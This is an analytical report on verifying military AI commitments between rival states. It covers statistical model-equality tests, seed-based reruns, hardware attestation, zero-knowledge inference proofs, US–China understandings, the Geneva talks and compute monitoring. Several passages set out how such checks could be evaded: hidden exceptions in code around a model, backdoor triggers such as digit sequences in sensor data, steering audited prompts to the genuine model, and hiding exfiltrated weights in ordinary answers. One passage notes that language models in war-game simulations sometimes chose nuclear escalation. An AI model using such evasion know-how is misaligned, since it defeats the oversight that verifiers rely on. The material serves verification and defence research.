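When the inspector collects the fine, however, as the transport company does in Munich, theory predicts that a larger fine reduces cheating because it makes inspection more rewarding. *Encouraging Compliance* (Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues, 2014) compared fines for cheating with bonuses for compliance, in a game where theory predicts that fines deter cheating and bonuses encourage it. Fines did deter cheating. Evidence from outside the laboratory is less clear. Rauhut and Junker cite some field studies in which punishment reduced crime and others in which it did not, as well as a large review that found no consistent effect of harsher sentences.

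### From students to governments

The players in Berlin earned about 25 marks each in an hour, and a wrong decision cost them a mark or two. The size of the stakes may matter less than the ratio of possible loss to possible gain. Yielding gained B 1.60 marks if A was bound and cost it 1.60 if A was free, so B's credibility threshold was 50%. Even with 10% noise, about 95% of the reports that A was bound were true, so B was far above its threshold nearly every time it yielded. Standing down in front of A's missiles might require 99% confidence. Huck and Müller's experiment did not test whether people would act on a 95% report if they stood to lose a hundred times what they could gain.

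Governments also get less practice than the players in these experiments. With 10% noise, 21 of the 31 first movers did not commit themselves in the first round, and most learned to do so only after seeing how others responded. In *Do People Make Strategic Moves?*, Poulsen and Roos (2009) studied a bargaining game where a player could gain by committing not to see the other's demand, and found that people learned to do this only after a substantial time. A nuclear crisis is more like a first round than a tenth, so A's leaders might fail to use a commitment that would have worked.

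Players in B's role needed to learn much less. In those same first rounds, B yielded after 11 of the 13 reports that A was bound. Across all the noisy rounds, B resisted after about 8% of such reports, slightly less often than players with perfect information did. The students knew some game theory and could have followed Bagwell's reasoning, but they mostly treated an accurate report as a fact and chose the best reply to it.

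This is the finding most likely to carry over to governments. It does not depend on practice or on anyone calculating an equilibrium, and officials have more reasons than the students did to doubt what an opponent will do. The exact frequencies are much less likely to carry over, because even in the laboratory people often move in the direction theory predicts without matching its numbers. Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2019) also found this in *Rules and Commitment in Communication*, when they tested how commitment affects what people disclose.

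The habit of believing reports can also hurt B. In the first round of the ten-round session, three players who had stayed free drew chips that made their envelopes falsely report that they had committed. Two of their opponents believed the report and yielded, which gave those free players the highest payoff in the game. The players had no control over the draw, but a government that ran its own command centre might be able to choose which report B received.

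## Tests of methods for proving which AI model is running

The type of deployment proof affects how easily A could choose the report that B receives. B can compare the system's outputs with those of the disclosed model, A's hardware can sign a statement of what it has loaded, or A can attach a cryptographic proof to each computation. Researchers have tested these methods mainly on commercial AI services. Customers of these services have a problem like B's because they see only the text a large language model returns, and the company could save money by secretly running a cheaper model.

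### Comparing outputs

The simplest check needs no help from the company. An auditor with a copy of the claimed model sends the same prompts to the service and to the copy, then tests whether both sets of answers could have come from the same model. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats this as a standard statistical problem of comparing two samples.

One version of their test counts the positions at which two answers have the same token (a word or piece of a word). Call this count $k$. If $x$ and $x'$ are answers from the auditor's copy, and $y$ and $y'$ are answers from the service, the distance between the two sources is

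$$\mathbb{E}[k(x,x')] + \mathbb{E}[k(y,y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ means the average. If both sources are the same model, answers from different sources match as often as answers from the same source, and the distance is about zero. To see how large a distance chance alone could produce, the auditor repeatedly shuffles the answers between the two sets and recalculates it.

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, tried the test on quantized models. Quantization stores a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, less precisely so that the model costs less to run. With smaller models, the test usually detected the quantized version only about 5% of the time. That was also the false alarm rate they had set, so the result would not help an auditor distinguish an honest company from a dishonest one. The test did better with larger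 models, but its detection rate fell to about 5% when 20% of the answers came from the substitute and the rest from the genuine model.

Cai and colleagues also trained classifiers to recognise a model by its style. Earlier researchers had used this approach to tell different models apart with about 98% accuracy, but it did no better than chance at telling a quantized model from the original. A company could also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model.

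Honest companies also complicate these tests, because they run the same model with different software and settings. Cai and colleagues sent 100 prompts to several services with the randomness turned off, and the answers never exactly matched those from their own copy of the model. *API-TAIL*, a 2026 paper from TokenRhythm Technologies, tries to allow for such differences. The auditor measures how surprising each answer would be if the claimed model had written it, then adjusts for one overall level of randomness, since the settings honest companies use tend to shift all the answers together. Answers that remain extremely surprising suggest that the company has substituted another model.

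This method did much better than the older test, but its results varied with who served the substitute model. When one company served the substitute with its usual settings, the method detected 69% of cases in which a tenth of the answers were false. When the substitute's own developer served it, the method detected none of these cases, even with 400 requests instead of 200.

An auditor must also decide which differences count. *Contagious Fingerprints* (2026) studies models that change partway through a conversation. In its tests, a score based on the claimed model's own probabilities raised an alarm every time someone changed the randomness setting. Scores from a classifier were better suited to testing only which model was answering. A and B would have to agree in advance whether changing a setting breaks the commitment.

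Passing such a test is weak evidence of honesty. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which applied Gao and colleagues' test to resellers of AI models, warns against treating a pass as certification, since the test covers only the answers the auditor collected. B is in a worse position than that auditor, because A could leave the disclosed model untouched and put the hidden exception in the code around it. Every answer to B's prompts would then come from the right model.

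### Repeating a computation

The auditor can make a much stronger comparison if the company reveals how it made its random choices. A language model scores every possible next token, and the software usually adds a random number to each score and picks the token with the highest total. Those random numbers come from a starting value called a seed. An auditor with the same weights and seed can work out almost exactly which token should have appeared.

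Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, built a test on this. Small rounding differences between computers mean that even honest reruns sometimes disagree, but over 98% of tokens matched. For each token, they measured how far the provider's choice $t$ fell short of the auditor's choice $\hat t$:

$$\delta = (\ell_{\hat t} + T g_{\hat t}) - (\ell_t + T g_t)$$

Here $\ell$ is the model's score for a token, $g$ is the random number and $T$ is the temperature, which sets how much randomness to add. When the tokens match, $\delta$ is zero. Rounding errors usually produce small gaps and a different model produces larger ones, so the auditor averages $\delta$ over many tokens.

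The tests covered three models of 8 to 30 billion parameters, with about a million tokens for each configuration. They detected severe quantization within 300 tokens, but usually needed 1,000 to 5,000 to detect subtler changes. They could not reliably detect a small change in the largest model's sampling temperature when honest results from different types of chip were pooled. They could detect it when the auditor's hardware and software matched the provider's, so B would want the same chips as A.

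| Test | Substitution | Detection | False alarms | Evidence used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' test, as run by Cai and colleagues | 20% of answers from a quantized model | About 5% | 5% | Answers of up to 50 tokens to 25 prompts |
| *API-TAIL* | 10% of answers from another model | At least 69% in 13 of 16 settings | At most 6.9% | 200 answers, costing under $0.16 in charges |
| *Contagious Fingerprints* | Another model takes over a conversation | 89–95% | 2–7% | Four exchanges |
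| Karvonen and colleagues | Severe (4-bit) quantization | AUC above 0.999 | Up to 1% | 300 tokens |

AUC measures how well a test separates honest from dishonest cases. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, so an AUC score is not a detection probability.

Karvonen and colleagues found that a provider could also supply compressed records of the model's internal activity, which revealed severe quantization after only two tokens. But these records show only that the text is consistent with the model, because a provider could write any text, run the model over it and hand over genuine records. Checking the random choices used to generate the text rules this out.

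*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) uses the same idea to protect against an attacker who controls a company's server and smuggles out the model's weights by hiding them in ordinary answers. A separate machine reruns a random selection of logged answers and looks for tokens the model should not have chosen. For a 30-billion-parameter model, this cut the information an attacker could hide to less than 0.5%, so a theft that would otherwise take about a day would take more than 200 days. The paper gives the false alarm rate as below 1% in its abstract and 0.01% later.

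The method relies on a trustworthy checking machine, a log that nobody can alter unnoticed, and a secret random choice of which answers to check. As in inspection games, an attacker who knew which answers would go unchecked could cheat only on those. For A's missiles, the two governments would have to agree on a machine that both trusted to hold the model and the log.

Even then, a decision can be rerun only after it has been made. A thief who needs 200 days gives the defender time to respond. But a hidden exception in A's procedure might depart from the disclosed rule only once, when it launched the missiles, and a rerun would come too late to prevent the launch.

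### Attestation by hardware

Attestation checks the software before it makes a decision. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes how AI companies use it to protect customers' prompts. The company publishes its source code and the hash of the finished program. Special hardware signs a certificate identifying the code that is running, and a customer compares the certificate with the published hash before sending a prompt. Public logs keep old certificates so that auditors can later check what ran on a particular day.

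A certificate for A's system could cover the code around the model as well as the model itself, so it could reveal an exception that comparing outputs would miss. B might need to see only hashes, as long as someone it trusted had examined the code they came from.

Attestation also adds little overhead. Cai and colleagues ran a model of 8 billion parameters on an Nvidia H100 chip with and without the protected mode. The protected system produced about 3% fewer tokens per second with 64 simultaneous requests and about 15% fewer with one. The wait for the first token grew by 9% to 16%. They did not try to defeat the protection, so their experiment gives no detection probability.

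The method replaces trust in the operator with trust in the chip's manufacturer, including its signing keys, its built-in software and the chip's resistance to leaks (Song 2026, *FlashProve-Next*). That is a lot to ask of a rival, because Intel, AMD and Nvidia are American companies. If A were the United States, B would have to believe that no American agency could obtain a key and sign a false certificate. Attestation is also weaker when the machine's owner has physical access to it, as A would in its own command centre. The protection declared for the H100 does not cover sophisticated physical attacks, according to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*.

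### Proving a computation

Cryptographic proofs let B check a computation without trusting the machine that performed it. First, A publishes a commitment, a short string computed from the model's weights that ties A to those weights. When the model answers a prompt, A's computer records the intermediate values and turns the record into equations that hold only if every step followed correctly from the one before. B then tests random combinations of the equations. False records are overwhelmingly likely to fail, because A could not know in advance which combinations B would test. In practice, A's computer derives the random choices from a hash of the record, so B does not have to supply them.

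In late 2025, *DiFR* still described these proofs as impractical, citing an estimate that zkLLM, a 2024 system, would need 18 days to prove a 2,000-token answer. A year later, Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, proved 4,096 tokens from a 32-billion-parameter model in 92.5 seconds on one graphics chip, for about 6.4 cents. Producing a proof took 41 to 50 times as long as running the model, and checking it took 19 seconds on one processor core. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, the chance of accepting a false proof is at most about $2^{-103}$, or one in $10^{31}$.

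In the same month, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve and suggested that such proofs could help verify limits on the pace of AI development. Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that proving costs 70 to 95 times as much as running the model. According to Solberg's comparison of the two systems, FlashProve handles a model with about 400 billion parameters, of which each token uses about 16 billion, and each proof checks one token by default.

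FlashProve also hides the weights, whereas Solberg estimates that his proofs would leak a secret model after about 20,000 uses. A proof that revealed only compliance would ease the problem Coe and Vaynman identified, that an inspector may learn enough to attack. But B could not study a hidden model for loopholes, so even after confirming that A was using the model it had committed to, B would still have to trust A about much of what that model did.

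Both systems produce proofs about a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, because ordinary computer arithmetic involves rounding that can vary from run to run. In a test on Wikipedia text, Solberg's version and the original model gave the same most likely next token 86.3% of the time. If A ran the original in its command centre, the proof would be about a slightly different model from the one making the decisions. For the proof to apply, A would have to put the whole-number version in charge of its missiles.

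Several researchers have cut costs by proving only a random part of each computation.

| System | Model | Time to produce a proof | What the proof checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM, as run by Anchuri and colleagues (2026) | Llama-2, 7 billion parameters | 388 seconds | The whole computation |
| Anchuri and colleagues' own method | The same | About 6 milliseconds | Values along a path through the network |
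| *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) | Llama-2, 70 billion parameters | 21 minutes, after 13.5 hours to run the whole-number model | 5 of 163 parts |
| Solberg | Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters | 92.5 seconds | Every token of the answer |

The figures for Anchuri and colleagues come from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*. The savings are very large, but a partial proof is less likely to detect cheating when less of the computation is false. If a cheater falsified half of the 163 parts in *Seal, Then Sample*, a random choice of five would include at least one false part about 97% of the time. If the cheater falsified only one part, the chance would be 5 in 163, or about 3%.

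Song points out that even a complete proof shows that the provider holds a valid record of the computation, but not which machine performed it. A could run the disclosed model on a separate computer, send B a valid proof of every answer, and let different software control the missiles.

### Cheating once

A company that substitutes a cheaper model has to do it often, or it saves little money. Song designed his checks around such a company. If a fraction $\sigma$ of the computation is false, the chance that all of $k$ random checks miss it is

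$$(1-\sigma)^k$$

With Song's default settings, $\sigma$ is one half and $k$ is 105 for each kind of check. The chance of a miss is then $2^{-105}$, so a cheater who tried $2^{64}$ times would have less than one chance in $2^{40}$ of success. But a provider that falsified slightly less than half of the computation could pass every time, because his guarantee doesn't cover it. Users can choose a stricter limit, but lowering it from 50% to 10% raises the total number of checks from 315 to 2,073.

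That trade-off may be sensible for a customer buying text, but for B, one false decision could be the surprise attack. If a hidden exception affected one part in a million of A's computation, 105 random checks would have about a 0.01% chance of finding it.

None of these tests involved a military system or a government trying to defeat the check. The researchers chose the forms of cheating themselves, mostly quantized models, substitute models and altered settings. Rinberg and colleagues came closest to modeling a state-level adversary. They assumed that the attacker fully controlled the server, and wanted their method to help defend against most operations by the most capable cyber powers. But they excluded leaks through side channels such as timing, and did not try to defend against an attacker with unrestricted physical access, which A would have because it would own the building.

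The measured detection probabilities are therefore probably too high for B's purposes, since A would look for a substitution that nobody had tested.

### A chain of four links

The one-in-$10^{31}$ figure in *Sable* is the chance that a false proof passes a check that works correctly. A programming mistake is far more likely. In FlashProve, for example, a computer has checked the mathematical proofs of the protocol, but the developers have only tested the programs that run it. B also has to believe several things that no cryptographic proof establishes.

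Imagine that A combines a cryptographic proof with attestation. B is 99.99% sure that the proof came from the right model, 95% sure that the attesting hardware is honest, 80% sure that this system controls A's forces, and 90% sure that the disclosed rule describes what the model does. These percentages are invented for illustration. If the four links are independent, B's overall confidence is

$$0.9999 \times 0.95 \times 0.80 \times 0.90 \approx 68\%$$

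Better cryptography would hardly change the result:

| Improvement | Overall confidence |
|---|---|
| None | 68% |
| Right model: from 99.99% to 100% | 68% |
| Honest hardware: from 95% to 99% | 71% |
| Rule describes the model: from 90% to 99% | 75% |
| System controls the forces: from 80% to 99% | 85% |

The links may not be independent. A government willing to tamper with its hardware might also be willing to build a second control system. If the links tend to fail in the same cases, overall confidence is higher than 68%, up to a maximum of 80%, the confidence in the weakest link. If they tend to fail in different cases, overall confidence is lower, but no lower than about 65%, which is 100% minus the sum of the four links' chances of failure.

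In the earlier examples, 68% confidence would be more than enough for a threat that deters B at 9%, but far too little for a promise that B must be 99% sure of before standing down. To reach 99%, B would have to be about 99.7% sure of each of the three weaker links.

The weakest step in this example is establishing that the attested machine controls the missiles, and these experiments tested that step least. B would need to trace the machine's connections and rule out any other machine that could give the same orders, which is closer to traditional arms inspection than to computer science.

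### How much testing can rule out

B could try to strengthen the 90% link by running the disclosed model through many invented crises. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, argue that AI has no test for harmful behaviour comparable to the physical measurements that identify some weapons. They give the example of the SS-20 and the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors could tell them apart by measuring neutrons from their warheads. They also argue that methods for examining a model's inner workings are not yet reliable enough to convince all experts.

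Without such a measurement, B has to count failures. Let $p$ be the chance that the model breaks its rule in a randomly chosen crisis. The chance that it passes $n$ independent tests without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. B can be 95% confident that $p$ is below the value at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad\text{so}\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 20, which is 2.996. After 300 clean tests, B can say the failure rate is below about 1%. B needs about 30,000 clean tests to lower the limit to one in 10,000. If the model fails once, B needs about 47,000 tests in total to support the same claim.

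A failure rate of one in 10,000 may still be too high. If A's system interpreted 100 alerts a year and failed at that rate, it would have about a 10% chance of at least one failure in ten years. Rare failures have also appeared in simulations. Fujimoto and Benz describe an experiment by Rivera and colleagues in which five language models played national leaders. They chose peaceful actions more often than escalation, but most occasionally chose violent or nuclear escalation.

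The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent and resemble the situations in which A would use the system. If B wrote 300 crisis scenarios and reworded each one 100 times, it would have 30,000 tests, but the model might respond the same way to every version of a scenario. B would then have little more evidence than 300 tests provide, and could rule out only a failure rate above about 1%. There have also been too few nuclear crises for anyone to have a representative sample.

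A deliberate exception is even harder to find. If its trigger appeared in one of every million crises that B invented, B would have a 97% chance of missing it in 30,000 tests. A could also choose a trigger that B would never think to include, such as a sequence of digits in a sensor reading, and send that sequence when it wanted to attack.

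## Present military AI commitments and the standards proposed for them

B can test A's software only against a promise that makes clear what the software may do. American and Chinese leaders have reached two understandings about military AI since November 2024, and the members of a UN weapons convention have agreed to work on rules for autonomous weapons. All three are much vaguer than A's two-clause procedure.

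### Human control of nuclear weapons

Presidents Biden and Xi "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" when they met in Lima on 16 November 2024, according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said the two countries had never made this statement before (*On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024). Dawn reported that China's official summary echoed the point.

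The clearest violation would be a system that could launch nuclear weapons without any person deciding to do so. Other cases are harder to judge. Software might classify warning-sensor data as an attack and give a president six minutes to approve the only response it recommends. The president would make the decision, but with almost no independent basis for it. If A's missiles were nuclear, nobody would decide to launch them at the moment of automatic retaliation, but A could argue that its leaders made that decision when they switched the system on.

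The American readout does not define "control", so B could not use it to prove that either arrangement was a breach. The two presidents also affirmed a need, which is weaker than promising to act on it. The readout provides for no inspections or exchange of data, so B would have to look for evidence in A's war plans, the design of its command system, its exercises or the testimony of insiders. Most of this evidence is secret, and satellites cannot observe any of it.

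### The Shenzhen understanding

Trump and Xi went further in Shenzhen in November 2026, according to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, but he gave two versions of what they agreed in an interview reported by Reuters. He first said that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", where "SI" is short for "super intelligence", the administration's term for AI. He later said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

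The two versions differ greatly in what would count as a violation on a battlefield. Suppose an officer approves an operation each morning and 500 drones then choose their own targets. Under the first version, there are 500 violations a day, because each drone picks its target without a person, while under the second there are none, because a human launched the operation. Neither version defines what being "involved" requires. An officer who approves a list of targets every few seconds is involved, but may not be exercising any judgement.

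Some of the evidence would be easier to find than evidence about nuclear command. If a drone attacks a new target while its radio link is jammed, no human can be approving the attack. The other side might also capture a drone and examine its software. But this evidence comes from fighting. In peacetime, a drone that needs human approval can look identical to one that doesn't, and A could turn one into the other with an update.

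Bessent said the understanding included safeguards besides human involvement, but the Reuters account does not identify them or describe any verification. Eight days after the interview, Udinmwen reported that neither side had explained how the understanding would work (*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

### The Geneva decision

On 21 November 2026, talks in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons ended with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord on lethal autonomous weapons by 2028. Seven countries had unsuccessfully proposed starting negotiations on a rulebook, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). About 100 countries wanted legally binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree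 to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). The convention has 128 parties and decides by consensus, so any one of them could block a verification clause.

The Geneva decision contains no rules about weapons yet, so no state can violate it by building or using one. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the draft that the convention's expert group had reached by 18 December 2025, suggests what the rules might be. It covers weapon systems that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks, even if a person set the parameters for the targets beforehand.

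The draft would prohibit using such a weapon if its effects could not be anticipated and limited as the laws of war require. It also calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Under the draft, states should limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks a weapon can make on its own, and should prevent it from significantly changing its mission without human intervention.

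Breaking some of these rules would leave visible evidence. If a state had announced that a weapon would operate only in a certain area for six hours, an attack outside that area or in the seventh hour would be easy to recognise as a breach. But the draft does not require states to announce such limits to one another. It is harder to establish whether a commander could have anticipated a weapon's effects, because that depends on test results and training that the state keeps to itself.

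The draft would have each state review its own weapons and investigate its own incidents. It encourages states to exchange information about their legal reviews voluntarily, within the limits of national security. It gives no state the right to check another's weapons. Even these provisions may stay optional. According to a UN transcript, Turkey said it could join consensus on the expert group's final report on the understanding that the elements listed there created no new legal obligations.

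### Tracing who can fire a weapon

In 2021, Mittelsteadt applied Nitze's definition of effective verification to AI and suggested how inspectors might examine a deployed weapon. They would try to determine whether a machine such as a drone contains AI and, if so, which of its functions the AI can control.

Mittelsteadt divides a drone into two kinds of zone so that inspectors don't have to read all of its software. The owner can keep "quarantine zones" secret, but inspectors must assume that AI controls everything inside them. "Verification zones" are open to inspection and include any function reserved for humans, such as firing. Inspectors trace every instruction that can reach the firing mechanism. The weapon passes if every instruction comes from a human operator through verification zones. If any instruction could come from a quarantine zone, inspectors must treat the weapon as one that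 AI can fire.

This would help with the weakest link in the earlier chain of evidence, which is whether the machine B has checked controls A's forces. An inspector who starts at the weapon and works backwards does not have to find every computer in the country that might send it commands. If a model cannot fire anything, B also does not have to predict how it will behave. In the earlier example with invented percentages, dropping the link between the disclosed rule and the model's behaviour would raise B's confidence from 68% to 76%. In this respect, a promise to keep humans in charge is easier to verify than a promise that an automated system will follow a particular procedure.

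Inspectors still could not tell whether the human operator thinks before pressing the button. They would also see only the weapons A showed them, as they were that day. Besides the hash check, Mittelsteadt suggests looking for later changes with a monitor that records the faint radiation a computer gives off as it runs code. An unusual reading could mean that someone has altered the program. He presents these as ideas for engineers to investigate.

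### Proposals for training compute

Most of the other proposals concern the large computers that train AI models. In *Trust, but P(verify)*, an essay written with James McKeon, Panda (2026) warns that writers on AI often confuse two kinds of nuclear verification. The IAEA looks inside a country to confirm that its civilian nuclear programme is civilian, while arms control verification lets states judge whether their rivals are keeping to agreed limits. Writers usually apply the IAEA model to the computing power used to train or run AI, but a promise about A's missile software is a matter for arms control verification.

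Baker and colleagues want states to be able to detect violations even when a government is determined to hide them. They limit their proposal to activities that use thousands of AI chips for several months and describe six layers of verification.

| Layer | What it would examine | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | The chips' own logs of their activity | Severe security problems, including untrusted suppliers |
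| Network taps | Data passing between chips | The strongest versions need new hardware |
| Analog sensors | Physical signs of computing, such as power use | Probably needs separate, trusted computers for the analysis |
| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | Depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inconsistencies in what staff say | Depends on how well people can lie |
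| National intelligence | Human, cyber and signals intelligence | Hard for third parties to check |

Baker and colleagues think a full version of any one layer could verify compliance by itself. But they expect cheats will probably get round the first three until engineers make substantial progress, which leaves the three that rely on people and intelligence services. If each layer had a 30% chance of detecting a violation, independently of the others, those three together would have a 66% chance of detecting it and all six would have an 88% chance.

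The layers that depend on people would work much better for a large training run than for a change to A's missile software. If each person who knows about a violation has a 0.5% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 63% when 200 people know and 5% when only ten engineers know.

Scher and Thiergart describe a method that comes close to Harold Brown's first test, that monitoring should reveal any violation large enough to matter. A data centre records what its chips have done, inspectors verify as much of the record as they can, and the owner argues that too little unverified chip time remains for a forbidden training run.

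For example, a centre with 10,000 chips has 900,000 chip-days in 90 days. If a forbidden run needs 100,000 chip-days and inspectors verify 95% of the centre's activity, the 45,000 unverified chip-days are too few for the run. But ten such centres would have 450,000 unverified chip-days and could split the run. To prevent this, inspectors would have to verify about 98.9% of the activity at all ten. Scher and Thiergart expect a cheating state to spread its training in this way, so monitoring might have to include fairly small data centres.

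Better algorithms would cause the same difficulty even at a single centre. If engineers learned to do the forbidden training with a third of the computing, it would need only about 33,000 chip-days and could be hidden in the 45,000 that are unverified. Daley makes the related point that more efficient algorithms could let a state stay below a computing limit and still produce the kind of model the limit was meant to prevent.

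Daley's test case is an agreement under which the United States and China would declare every training run above a certain size in advance and let the other side monitor it. This would give each side warning without stopping either from developing AI. Evidence would also be easier to interpret than under a numerical limit, because a single undeclared run above that size would be a breach. But he thinks a country that expected a lasting, decisive advantage from being first would have little reason to join.

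The code that controls A's missiles might run on one computer, and none of these regimes would reveal a few changed lines in it. Scher and Thiergart do consider models already in use. They say that monitoring every running copy of a model is critical for many agreements but difficult, because the verifier has to know where all the copies are. They suggest preventing the model from leaving a closely guarded data centre. That might work for a system that advises generals, but a drone that must keep operating when its radio is jammed has to carry its model on board.

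They also suggest designing AI systems that refuse to violate international agreements. They think this is probably feasible for current systems after a few years of research, but may be extremely difficult for more capable ones. In A's command centre, this safeguard would stop working if someone replaced the model.

### When software can change in minutes

Under Brown's second test, B has to detect a change to A's software and respond before A can exploit it. If A can launch an attack an hour after changing its software and B needs a day to protect its forces, B can't respond in time even if it detects the change instantly.

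Suppose B checks A's software at unpredictable times, on average every $m$ hours, and each check detects a forbidden change with probability $d$. If $w$ is the time between the change and the last moment when B could still respond effectively, the chance of timely detection is

$$1-e^{-dw/m}$$

With a check every 12 hours on average and an 80% chance that each one detects the change:

| Time A needs to exploit the change | Time B needs to respond | Time left for detection | Chance of timely detection |
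|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 24 hours | None | 0% |
| 1 hour | 30 minutes | 30 minutes | 3% |
| 24 hours | 1 hour | 23 hours | 78% |
| 72 hours | 24 hours | 48 hours | 96% |

To reach 96% in the second row, B would have to check every seven or eight minutes, which would require a nearly continuous signal from A's hardware. The formula also assumes that each check has an independent chance of catching A. If one check in five fails because A has a trick that defeats every check on that machine, repeating the checks can't raise B's chance of catching A above 80%.

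The two governments could gain more time by agreeing that any new version must wait 72 hours before taking control. A's machines would have to enforce the delay, and B would have to be sure that A had no second set of machines without it. Even if A were honest, its urgent security patches would also have to wait three days. A might accept that for missile software it seldom changes, but an army at war would be much less likely to accept it for drones that it updates every week to get past enemy jamming.

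A more lasting problem is that software can be copied. After destroying a missile under the INF Treaty, the Soviet Union would have needed a factory and time to build another. A can delete a forbidden program and keep a copy on a disk. B may be able to verify which program A has loaded, but it cannot verify that A has no copy of the forbidden one. The Soviet Union would have found it harder to rebuild its missile force after closing its production lines and disbanding its crews, whereas A could reinstall the program just as quickly after years of compliance.

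Training takes months, which gives B more time. Daley wants inspectors to monitor runs continuously, challenge suspicious activity quickly and have penalties ready, such as tougher inspections or the loss of market access. Once a model exists, a state can copy and replace it as easily as any other software. Daley notes that some models gain new abilities without another training run when they have more computing power to reason with. If more of a model's ability comes from this added computing power, inspectors who watch only training will get less warning.

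"Militarily significant" can still be a useful standard for software if it refers to what a change does rather than how long it is. Deleting three lines of code could remove the step at which an officer approves a launch, while adding 100,000 might only improve a map. The GGE on LAWS draft has suitable wording, although it applies only to a state's review of its own weapons. It calls for a review of modifications that significantly affect how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, or the effects it is likely to have.

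The number of weapons running the software also matters. Removing the approval step from one drone would make little difference to B in a war, but A could send the same update to 10,000 drones with hardly any more work, and that could make a large difference.

Brown's first test therefore gives opposite results depending on the machine. If B can inspect the machine, a hash reveals changes far too small to have any military importance, but if B does not know about the machine, B would miss even an entirely different procedure.

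### Why better monitoring may not settle the argument

Daley argues that better verification instruments can make agreement harder. He describes a loop in which state A fears that monitoring will expose its secrets, so it restricts what state B can see. B is then less sure that A is complying. Politicians and officials in B whose consent is necessary demand a higher standard of verification, which requires more access, and A becomes more afraid of spying.

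AI can speed up this loop by extracting more secrets from the same data. B might learn from a series of harmless-looking reports how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable A's computers are. B could also store the data and study it later with better AI, so A has to consider what B's future systems might find too.

Daley's example from nuclear testing is the theory that a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. The effect was real, but nobody could be sure how well it would work. Opponents of a test ban stressed the assumptions most favourable to a cheater and treated any remaining possibility of cheating as a reason to reject the ban. Supporters stressed the difficulty of muffling a test and the consequences of being caught. Daley thinks the same will happen with AI, and that the advantage will go to whoever can present every imaginable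 evasion as proof that an agreement can't be verified.

The dispute over the 150-kiloton limit gives Daley some support, since the Reagan administration demanded more accuracy once it had CORRTEX. But the United States asked for less verification in the Moscow Treaty and New START, when it was less afraid of Russia, so political relations may explain how much verification a government demands better than the quality of its instruments does. Daley's loop is most plausible between governments that already expect the worst of each other.

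Daley proposes that technical experts test possible ways of cheating before negotiators take fixed positions. The experts would agree on the threats to consider, disclose who paid for the work, repeat one another's tests and publish uncertainty ranges. A politician could still object to an agreement, but would find it harder to present an untested way of cheating as a fatal flaw. Daley expects these measures to slow the loop without stopping it.

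### How strict the standard should be

There is more reason to apply a stricter standard to A's missile software than there was for missiles. One changed instruction could decide a war, and B may not get a second chance to notice the change. B might therefore want to treat any unannounced change as a violation, even if it looks harmless.

This would lead to many disputes. Suppose A updates each of its 200 machines once a month, which makes 2,400 installations a year. If A's technicians report 1% of them late, B will find 24 violations a year even though A is honest. Krass thought that treating all violations as equally important would put too much strain on a treaty, and monthly software updates would soon test that prediction.

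B could be strict about access instead. Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could define a refusal to cooperate as a procedural violation, and that the verifier could presume the refusing state was hiding a more serious one. If A refused to open a command centre within the agreed time, B would not have to prove what software was running there. The rule would give A a strong reason to admit inspectors, but the presumption could be wrong, as it would have been for Iraq after 1996.

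For drones, a looser standard may be enough. If A secretly removed human approval from 500 of its 10,000 drones, B would have a 95% chance of finding at least one of them by inspecting 60 drones at random. If A altered only five, the chance would be about 3%, but five drones would seldom change the outcome of a war. B could accept that risk in return for fewer inspections, which would expose fewer of A's secrets. This works only if A cannot alter the rest of the fleet by radio after the inspectors leave.

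Panda and McKeon support tolerating some risk. They argue that good verification means avoiding worst-case thinking, but acknowledge that governments find this hard when a technology could do enormous harm. Fear of a Soviet first strike, for example, never entirely left American planning. They also say that the main obstacles to strong nuclear verification have been political, and expect the same with AI. Their advice makes sense for the drones but is less persuasive for A's promise not to strike first, because the worst case is why B wants that promise.

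A third possibility is to do without verification for now. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, argues for confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps to reduce secrecy and help rivals communicate. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold talks on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). Lonergan notes that the talks and the incident channel include no verification or enforcement and would not restrain either country's AI development. She thinks it is more useful to judge them by whether they reduce the risk of accidental escalation.

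Such a channel could help if a fault sent some of A's drones across B's border, because A could explain the fault before B's commanders assumed it was an attack. But an attacker would also have good reason to send that message, so the message alone should not change B's mind very much. B would have better reason to believe A if A also did something an attacker would avoid, such as giving the drones' positions or grounding the rest of the fleet.

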